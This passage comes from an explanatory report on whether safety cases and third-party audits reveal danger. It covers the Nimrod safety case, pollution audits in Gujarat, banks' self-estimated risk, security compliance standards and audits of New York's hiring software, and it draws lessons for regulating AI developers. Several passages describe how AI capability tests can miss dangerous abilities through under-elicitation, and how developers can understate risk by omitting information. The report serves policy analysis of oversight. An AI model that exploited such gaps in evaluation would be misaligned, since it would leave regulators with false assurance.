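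The mailing list contributor also doubts that reviewers are biased. The contributor sees no difference between how respected assessors approach a safety case and how others approach certification in civil aerospace, and knows of companies that present the same case for the same equipment in both settings. This is one person's impression of colleagues they admire, so it is weak evidence about the average assessor, but it does make it less likely that every reviewer is unable to see past the writer's point of view.

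Wilkinson's remedy requires regulators who can judge an unfamiliar argument. Each company writes its own, so officials can't use a common checklist and have to know the engineering well enough to notice what is missing. Wilkinson says that Leveson gives too little attention to the regulator's role, and that British and Australian regulators seem to have been more capable, higher in status and better paid than American ones, at least in the past. But this defends safety cases only in places that have such regulators, so it is less reassuring for New York, whose AI office is still very new.

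Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about which industries make a fair comparison. Leveson compares safety cases with the US military's approach to its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that a single organisation runs that fleet and has only a few classes of submarine, so it can write detailed rules that fit all of them. Oil platforms, by contrast, are of many kinds and are run by many companies. The most capable AI models are probably somewhere in between. A handful of companies build them by broadly similar methods, but each new model may have abilities that the rules for the last one didn't cover.

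Neither Leveson nor Wilkinson can show from accident rates that safety cases help or harm. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson rightly objects that she gave no source, and says that published figures, for example from the North Sea, don't support her claim. But the North Sea figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case system started there, so they can't show whether safety improved when it was introduced. Wilkinson also explains that ordinary workplace injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a major disaster, and major disasters are too rare to reveal a trend.

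Finally, Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies too heavily on Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed example. This is partly fair, because BAE's concealment and QinetiQ's failure to read the reports would have defeated almost any method. But military mismanagement can't explain the complaints Cullen heard about the railways, which came from civilian companies under a civilian regulator. Wilkinson also says that mature systems, such as those in Britain and Australia, already apply most of Leveson's recommendations. That may be true of the offshore industry, and the railways may have improved in the decade after Cullen's inquiry.

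### What companies learned from writing safety cases

Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy, on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British system. Vectra found good support for the view that the safety case regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. It attributed this to companies having to review their systems and processes methodically, some for the first time.

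Opinions differed on whether safety cases improved a company's overall safety culture, but were generally positive, and workers seemed to understand major hazards better. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. Vectra reported that in one or two instances the expense could make it uneconomic to continue operating.

This somewhat supports the sharpening hypothesis. But Vectra reviewed people's opinions of safety cases, and people who have spent years on a task may overrate its value. A company that had never examined its hazards systematically would also learn something from doing so even if no official read the result. If that explains the benefit, the regulator helped by making the company do the work at all, and the benefit might shrink with each new edition. AI developers who already test their models thoroughly would then have less to gain than an oil company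 writing its first safety case.

### Can the format itself encourage bias?

Many engineers draw safety cases as diagrams in a format called goal structuring notation. The main claim, such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe", goes at the top. The smaller claims that would together make it true go below it, followed by the claims that support those, and finally the evidence. This makes it easy to see which evidence is supposed to support which claim.

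A diagram can also make a weak argument look complete. Kelly gives the example of one that claims "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the list of hazards, when the real situation is less straightforward. In the Nimrod's case, a reader who followed such a reference would have found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave similarly worries that engineers who start from the conclusion that the equipment is safe may fit their logic to it. He has seen diagrams several yards long, and warns that people take false comfort from complexity.

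Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment to test whether the choice of notation influences the structure of a safety case argument. He thought this mattered because he believed researchers had already shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. However, an effect on structure would not necessarily mean that engineers miss more hazards, because two people can organise an argument differently and still include the same hazards.

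BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical systems, says there is some evidence that goal structuring notation leads to confirmation bias, because engineers are asked to find an argument that the system is safe. It adds that the notation has few ways to express doubt. An engineer can give a claim a yellow background to show that there is evidence against it, but the notation has no way to work out how this affects the claims that depend on it, which should become doubtful too.

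*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that engineers can improve their practice substantially without new notations or tools. The Nimrod record supports this, because QinetiQ hadn't read BAE's reports and a better diagram wouldn't have helped.

### Safety work that can't change anyone's mind

Confirmation bias can lead people to misjudge evidence, but some safety work produces no useful evidence at all. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. "Probative" is a legal term for evidence that helps to prove something. Rae and Alexander see the problem in past accidents and everyday safety work, and want to help people investigate how much their current activities prove.

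One way to apply the idea is to ask whether the activity would have had a different result if the system had been dangerous. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case fails this test. Its staff hadn't read the reports and would have signed regardless of what they contained, so the signature was no evidence that the aircraft was safe.

The railway audits in Cullen's inquiry are a less extreme example. Auditors who checked a company's records against its safety case could discover that staff had skipped an inspection, but not that the safety case had left out a hazard. Their audits were evidence that the company was following its plan, and were misleading only when someone treated them as evidence that the plan was good.

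This problem differs from dishonesty. BAE hid information about unresolved hazards, so its customer could have learned the truth by asking better questions. But if an activity could never have revealed the danger, reporting its results honestly won't help. Doing more of the activity can even make things worse, because people become more confident without learning anything new.

AI tests can have the same fault when their prompts are too weak to reveal what a model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. If even a dangerous model would appear harmless in these tests, running more of them with the same prompts would make the report look more thorough without adding evidence that the model is safe.

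Accidents are a biased sample, though, because investigators examine safety cases closely after people have died, and so mostly see the ones that failed. If an engineer noticed a fuel leak while writing a safety case and had it repaired, there would be no crash and probably no public record. The Nimrod crash shows how a safety case can give false assurance, but not how often that happens.

### Why nobody knows whether safety cases work

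Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, looked for research on whether safety cases are worth the money and effort compared with other safety work, and concluded that the evidence is poor. The main study they found, done for NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports on big projects that used safety cases were little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues also stress that weak evidence of a benefit does not show that safety cases have no benefit, and that researchers haven't properly tested most other safety activities either.

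It is hard to test whether safety cases prevent accidents. No company would pay to build the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, to compare the accidents. Even if one did, disasters are so rare that both versions would probably operate for years without one. Existing safety cases are also hard to study because companies publish few of them and often can't share their data.

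It is also hard to say what counts as part of a safety case. Suppose engineers run a simulation, find a fault and fix it, and then include the simulation in the safety case. Someone could credit the safety case with finding the fault, or say the engineers would have run the simulation anyway. Which is right depends on how the company works, so a result from one company may not apply to another.

Habli and colleagues think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and where, when and how, rather than whether they have any effect. A safety case almost certainly has some effect, good or bad, because it takes money and attention from other safety work. To find out how well safety cases work, researchers need to propose rival explanations of how a safety case changes what engineers do and then check which explanation fits best.

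A study of aircraft software, sketched as an example, would compare a safety case in goal structuring notation with a detailed list of hazards and with the standard documents that aviation software developers already produce. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers came to better understand how a software failure could endanger the aircraft. They would also count safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation.

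How much a safety case helps might depend on how new the technology is. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would do little for a conventional wheel-braking system, which engineers already understand, but would reduce incidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. Habli and colleagues add that too much rigour might backfire, for instance if formal mathematics made communication harder or hid doubts that are hard to formalise. AI models are more like the aircraft software, so by this reasoning a safety case could be more useful for them than for a familiar machine. It would also be harder to write, because engineers know less about how the system can fail.

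Such a study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would fund it. They think it would be more practical to watch engineers work on real safety cases, though this would give weaker evidence than an experiment. Researchers might find, for example, that a safety case helps only when its writers expect the regulator to review it rigorously, or that designers take its findings seriously only when they respect the people who wrote it. Both are hypothetical examples from Habli and colleagues, and nobody has yet established either one.

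## What happens when the author or the auditor gains from a low estimate of risk?

People who gain from a low estimate of risk tend to produce one, at least in the cases researchers have been able to check. Most people who worked on the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was safe. Money can bias an analysis in two ways, even when its author doesn't believe the system is safe.

Audit capture occurs when an auditor's judgement serves the company under audit, usually because that company chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. Bias can also enter earlier, when an author understates the risk because a regulator will act on the result. An independent auditor would not necessarily remove that bias, since even an honest auditor usually starts from what the author wrote. The best evidence comes from Indian factories for audit capture and from banks for understated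 risk.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire private auditors. The auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported the results to the factory and the regulator.

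The factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. A factory paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. The three-year limit didn't solve the problem, because a reputation for leniency also attracts other factories. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality.

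The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later and without warning. Auditors knew this could happen.
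- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit, and the most accurate half received about $1,050.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of these factories, where auditors had no reason to expect them.

### Why readings just below the limit were suspicious

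One of the pollutants was suspended particulate matter, which is the fine dust, soot and droplets in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met it. For 73% of factories, the auditor's reading fell in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit.

When the colleges took a second measurement at the same factories, they found only 19% in the narrow band and 59% above the limit. Two innocent explanations for such a cluster do not fit this result. Cleaning smoke costs money, so factories might have cleaned it just enough to pass, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most factories could barely meet. In either case, the second measurement should have found the same cluster.

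| Share of factories with particulate readings just below the limit | Old system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to flatter clients would have had no reason to hide those. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one, and less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

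Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The changes reduced this kind of false report by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better auditors joining the scheme. Auditors under the new rules still reported far more factories as just below the limit than the colleges did, so some false reporting continued.

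### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Water pollution fell, but there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

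The dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Factories seem to have responded to accurate reports only when officials were likely to act on them.

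The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. There is some evidence that the bonuses had their own effect, since the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't randomise that change, so something else could have caused the jump. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

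India's regulators let companies hire their own auditors, as was the practice in every other market Duflo and colleagues knew of. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Illinois will also have AI developers hire their own auditors.

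### How a lower estimate saves a bank money

In Gujarat the auditor was biased, but bank regulators have had problems with the authors, because large banks write the risk estimates used to set their own capital requirements.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks often prefer to have less capital because raising money from shareholders can be expensive. In 2007, Germany introduced Basel II, a set of international banking rules that let banks use their own models to calculate the capital for each loan, once a supervisor had approved the model. This was sensible because a bank needs less capital if its loans are safer, and it usually knows its borrowers better than an official does.

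The main number in the calculation is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A standard formula turns this probability into a "risk weight", and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by the risk weight. Suppose a bank lends a company €100 million without collateral:

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
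| 0.54% | 76% | €6.1 million |
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.2 million |

If the true probability of default is 0.54% and the bank reports 0.38%, it saves €0.9 million of capital on this loan, enough to support about €17 million of similar lending. Nobody outside the bank would find 0.38% absurd, and the borrower will almost certainly repay whichever figure is right. Under the older method, which smaller banks kept, the risk weight for such a loan was 100%, so the bank needed €8 million of capital however safe it thought the borrower was.

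### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to check these estimates for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new method. Supervisors had to examine each model first, so these banks moved their loans to the new method one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans for which its estimate determined how much capital it had to hold and others for which it didn't.

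This made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same company. One bank might have already moved its loan to the new method while another was still waiting for approval. Both estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but a low estimate saved capital only for the first bank. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that didn't.

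The low estimates were also wrong on average. Banks put the average probability of default at 1.8% for loans where the estimates affected capital, but 2.6% of those loans defaulted. For loans where the estimates didn't yet affect capital, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required the banks to hold €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

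That increase is much larger than the one in the worked example because the safest-looking loans had the worst estimates. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that about 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. The formula is steepest at low estimates, so lowering the estimate slightly saves a lot of capital. A bank needed €1.9 of capital for every €100 it lent in this group, but the actual default rate would have required €6.1.

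Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were further below the actual default rate than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The banks did not simply lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new method, which supervisors would have noticed. Supervisors had approved every model, but they may have missed the low estimates because staff left out unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, which no supervisor could check. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud.

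Supervisors were also at a disadvantage because a large bank could have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and they examined the models one at a time. They also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans, which didn't match the risk estimates. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans whose estimates affected capital and 7.9% on the others. The interest data cover only a small part of the sample, but the gap also appears when two banks lend to the same company. This suggests that the banks knew the first group of loans was riskier than they reported.

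### Honest mistakes and other explanations

Unintentional modeling errors don't seem to fully explain the low estimates. The study began during a financial crisis, when a model based on earlier, calmer years would predict too few defaults. But the estimates stayed too low through the recovery, when one would expect them to be too high. The same banks, in the same economy, showed no such bias in estimates that didn't affect capital.

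The errors were also largest where the banks had the most to gain. For the same company, banks with less capital gave lower estimates than banks with more. Some of the result for the safest-looking loans would appear even if every error were honest, because sorting loans by their estimates puts many whose estimates are too low by chance into the lowest group. But sorting also puts many whose estimates are too high by chance into the highest group, and even there the actual default rate was about 1.2 times the estimate.

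Selection is another possible explanation, since banks chose the order in which they submitted their portfolios and may have started with unusual ones. Comparing estimates for the same company removes much of this problem. Banks also had to start with models that had performed well and had enough data, which should have made those estimates more accurate. The differences between strong and weak banks appear among loans that had all moved to the new method, so the order of the move can't explain them.

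The hardest explanation to rule out is the "winner's curse". If several banks honestly estimate a company's risk, the most optimistic one may be the most eager to lend and so the most likely to get the business. The register then records its estimate but not the more cautious ones. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but point to the higher interest rates as a sign that banks knew about the risk, since a sincerely optimistic bank would more likely have charged less.

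Evidence from shared loans also makes the winner's curse less convincing as a full explanation. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, compared banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, so each had won part of the business. Banks with less capital still reported lower risk. Their estimates also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that the estimates contained less information.

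The rules came in two versions, and the mismatch between reported risk and actual losses was larger under the version that gave banks more freedom. This is evidence against a defense some banks might offer, that the rules were too rigid to let them correct a model they knew to be wrong.

### Estimates that the market tests every day

A bank's trading desk learns every evening how much it made or lost, whereas a loan can take years to go bad. For their trading, banks report value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed the reported figure about 0.63 times a quarter. This rate is the same for cautious and reckless banks, because a reckless bank should report a larger figure.

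*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of these figures from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. On average the banks looked honest, with losses exceeding their figures 0.54 times a quarter. But after a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Banks seem to have understated their risk most when they could least afford to hold more capital.

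A struggling bank might instead have a poor model that fails in a crisis. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. Supervisors count how often a bank's losses exceeded its estimate in the past year. A bank with up to four breaches stays in a "green" zone, and a fifth moves it into a "yellow" zone, with closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change sharply between four breaches and five, yet banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it.

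Market turbulence could explain some of that gap, because large losses tend to cluster and a bank with five breaches may be in the middle of a bad spell. But the link between low capital and later breaches remained strong when the researchers accounted for earlier breaches. It was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

The penalty for a low figure also comes late, and only if markets happen to expose it. A bank that needs capital today may accept the risk of a higher requirement next year, when raising money could be easier. An AI developer eager to release a model could likewise accept the risk of criticism that would come only after the release.

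### Where the comparison with AI developers holds

AI developers are in a similar position to the German banks. They write the analysis, know far more than the regulator, and may face expensive duties if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. This gives them an incentive to estimate low, which Anthropic has acknowledged in its own threshold decisions. They also have at least as much discretion as the banks, because there is no standard formula for turning test results into an estimate of catastrophic risk.

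A developer could produce a low estimate without falsifying anything. Suppose a tester suspects that a model would have done better on a hacking task with more time and better tools. That suspicion is soft information, like a loan officer's doubts about a borrower's managers. If the report omits it, every sentence can still be true. A regulator who has approved the developer's framework for assessing risk would not notice the omission. German supervisors likewise approved the banks' models and still received low estimates.

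Bank regulators have responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from a low estimate of risk. The later Basel III rules set a minimum for the default probabilities that banks may use and limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see advantages in simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which bases a bank's required capital on its size, regardless of its risk estimates. An equivalent for AI would be a safeguard required for every sufficiently large model, whatever its developer concludes about the danger. Such a rule gives developers less reason to understate risk, but it also burdens harmless models, which is the problem that risk-based rules were meant to solve.

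An AI developer's incentives differ somewhat from a bank's. A bank gains little by telling its supervisor that its borrowers are risky, but a developer may want customers and investors to know how capable its model is. That could raise some estimates of ability, though it gives the developer no reason to exaggerate the danger that remains after its safeguards.

### Where the comparison breaks

Researchers could detect the German banks' underestimates of risk because many loans default. Behn and colleagues had almost 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the new method, and roughly 6,000 of those loans defaulted. With so many defaults, chance can't explain the difference between the predicted default rate of 1.8% and the actual rate of 2.6%.

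Catastrophes are too rare for risk estimates to be checked against outcomes. Suppose a developer reports that its model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, but the true chance is ten times higher. The probability of no disaster in ten years is then 99.0%, compared with 99.9% if the developer were right. A decade without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of which figure was correct, even though the developer had understated the risk far more than the average German bank did. Even in banking, officials have complained that it is hard to judge estimates for loans that rarely default.

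The comparison between two banks that lend to the same company is also hard to repeat for AI, because each developer assesses its own model and there is normally no second estimate from someone with equal access and less to gain. Developers release too few models for a suspicious cluster just below a capability threshold to stand out, as a similar cluster did among hundreds of factories.

The method that exposed Gujarat's auditors is easier to apply to AI, because the engineering colleges measured the same smoke again and didn't have to wait for anyone to fall ill. An outside team could rerun a developer's tests on the same model and try harder than the developer did to bring out dangerous abilities. This would check the test results and might reveal under-elicitation. It would not show whether the developer had tested for the right dangers, or whether a given score means a one in 10,000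 or a one in 1,000 chance of disaster.

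## When does passing the audit replace finding the danger?

Passing the audit replaces finding the danger when auditors check a record of the work and nobody checks the danger itself. Auditors in Gujarat and banks in Germany stood to gain financially from low figures, but this can also happen when everyone is honest and wants the system to be safe.

Box-ticking compliance means meeting the wording of a requirement without reducing the risk behind it, and it often develops slowly. Suppose a regulator wants factories to be ready for a fire. Inspectors can't observe readiness directly, so the regulator requires a drill every six months and a signed form for each one. A busy manager learns that the inspector always asks for the forms but never times an evacuation, and starts holding shorter drills on quiet afternoons. Then the factory adds a night shift, which no drill covers. The forms are still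 accurate, but they are now poor evidence that the workers would escape a fire.

The manager in this example never lied. The regulator chose something it could check, the manager worked on what it checked, and after a few years the record had little to do with the risk.

### Two accounts of how this happens

The best-known description of the problem is *The Audit Society*, by the accounting scholar Michael Power. Auditing began with company accounts, but from the early 1980s it spread rapidly in Britain and North America to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power found that organisations changed their work because they expected to be audited. According to the London School of Economics' summary of the research, they adopted numerical measures of performance to become "auditable", and those measures then shaped what counted as performing well.

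*Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (CaMP Anthropology, 2026) gives an example from universities. The two academics recall constant pressure to concentrate on what auditors measured, such as efficiency savings and productivity, which drew them away from the teaching, research and pastoral care that they thought mattered. Writing minutes always leaves a record in the files, but helping a struggling student may not.

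The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that an organisation needs outsiders to believe in it, so it adopts the departments, policies and procedures they expect a responsible organisation to have. Its daily work has to follow practical needs, which often conflict with those procedures. Comparing the two would expose the conflict, so the organisation lets its work diverge from its procedures, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". In their example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. A factory needs "No Smoking" signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Companies also commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show they acted prudently.

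Meyer and Rowan argue that none of this requires fraud. Staff assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept credentials at face value. The Nimrod safety case became a paperwork exercise in much this way.

If Power is right, the headings a regulator requires will change which tests an AI developer's staff run, and they will spend less time on dangers that have no heading. If the developer instead decouples, its staff will test the model much as they would have anyway, while other people write the report. A regulator would then learn little from the report, though the company might understand the danger quite well.

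Decoupling is more likely when the product is hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan note that buyers can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but that a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. Protection against a rare catastrophe is even harder to judge than an education. However, their paper illustrates its theory without measuring anything, and it takes no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. Evidence from computer security comes closer to testing the theory.

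### Security problems that remain under full compliance

Companies have long written security documents both to guide the people who protect the network and to provide evidence that the company did what it should. Sometimes the second use has legal force. Choi (2025) explains in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that a 2018 Ohio law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have adopted suitable controls, such as those in a framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

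Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed its security standard exactly. They studied three American standards, for federal tax records, payment cards and the electric grid. Six researchers, averaging 14 years' experience in security, divided the standards among themselves and read them line by line. They recorded every requirement that could leave an organisation insecure and rated each problem by how likely it was to cause trouble and how serious that would be.

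They found 148 problems and rated three as extremely high risk, 25 as high, 60 as moderate and 60 as low. Four compliance experts then judged a sample of 49, confirming 36 from experience or from their own networks, calling 10 plausible and rejecting three.

| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax records | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 of 20 |
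| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 of 20 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 of 9 |

Many of the problems were gaps. The tax standard described how to restore a system from a backup after an attack but didn't require anyone to check that the backup was clean, so a technician could follow the instructions and reinstall the attacker's software. Other requirements were out of date. The same standard made users change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. An organisation that complied with such a requirement could end up less secure than one that used its own judgement.

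A few rules penalised extra care. Under the payment card standard, assessors made some additional checks only if a company had installed automated monitoring, which gave companies a reason not to install it. The researchers thought this flaw carried little risk, but the expert on the electric grid described a more serious version, in which grid operators could be fined for weaknesses they had found and reported themselves. This punished the operators that looked hardest. California's SB 53 likewise gives AI developers a reason to promise little in their safety frameworks.

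Compliance also took a lot of time. At New York City's cybersecurity agency, the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one audit of the tax standard. Companies that handle card payments often put off repairs, then assigned one or two people full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. The certificate wasn't strong evidence that Target was secure, though one breach doesn't discredit the standard, since even good security sometimes fails.

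The study is limited by its assumption that organisations do exactly what a standard requires. This is fairly realistic for audits, because all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, but it is less realistic for the organisations. The New York officials rejected two of the problems because their agency already did more than the standard required. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) also reports that organisations add their own security measures to fill gaps in compliance rules.

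The researchers deliberately gave the experts most of the serious problems, so the 36 confirmed ones are not a fair sample of the 148. The grid expert, who had helped write that family of standards, called seven of nine problems merely plausible and pointed out that related documents cover some of the gaps. The researchers expected that an expert with that background might be too kind to the standards. Nobody compared these organisations with similar ones that had no standard at all, which might well have been less secure.

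A checklist can improve if somebody is responsible for listening to people who find flaws in it. The researchers tried nine times over three months to report their findings to the US tax authority and got only automatic replies. The payment card council, by contrast, corrected one of its rules in the next version of its standard.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early example from AI regulation. Since July 2023, it has required employers that rely on automated tools to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

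Local Law 144 reduces bias to one main number, the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. American employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

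Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. Two companies could therefore use identical software and have different duties. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one.

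Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people who work for audit firms had told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several firms also had clients that paid for a legally required audit and then declined to publish it. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer to risk a city fine of at most $1,500 a day per violation rather than give evidence to someone who wants to sue for discrimination. Withholding a required audit is worse than innocent box-ticking, but the law created the temptation by requiring companies to publish evidence that could be used against them.

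A larger collection makes both the tools and the audits look worse. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so some employers did publish unfavorable results. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. It is unclear whether the favorable results meant anything, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered those included.

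Missing data can completely change an audit's result. Say a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8, but another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the true ratio would be 0.4 if the tool rejected them all and 1.4 if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they instead resemble the other applicants, the share falls to 28%.

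Some audits could not have found bias. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and about one report in six used it. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the tool treats real people. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" although data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed anyone.

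Much of this was legal. The law is precise about the ratio because a ratio is easy to specify. According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, it leaves the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can see the weakness too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software for their auditing company to automate the required tests, and the work left them concerned about the data, the choice of groups and the ratio itself.

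Poor enforcement made things worse. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the responsible city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department.

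This complicates the box-ticking explanation, because for two years hardly anyone checked the required documents. A stricter department would probably have obtained more complete ones. But both reviews examined only documents, so neither could show whether a tool was biased. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

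### When inspectors visit the workplace

Outside checks can reduce harm, and the best evidence comes from workplace safety. The effect of inspections is normally hard to measure. If inspectors mostly visit dangerous workplaces, those workplaces will have more injuries than others even if every visit helps, so *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) describes standard comparisons as potentially very inaccurate. California's safety agency, however, picks some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't.

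Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or wages, or made companies more likely to close. The drop in costs is important because it shows a change in what happened to workers and their employers, which a study of paperwork could not have shown.

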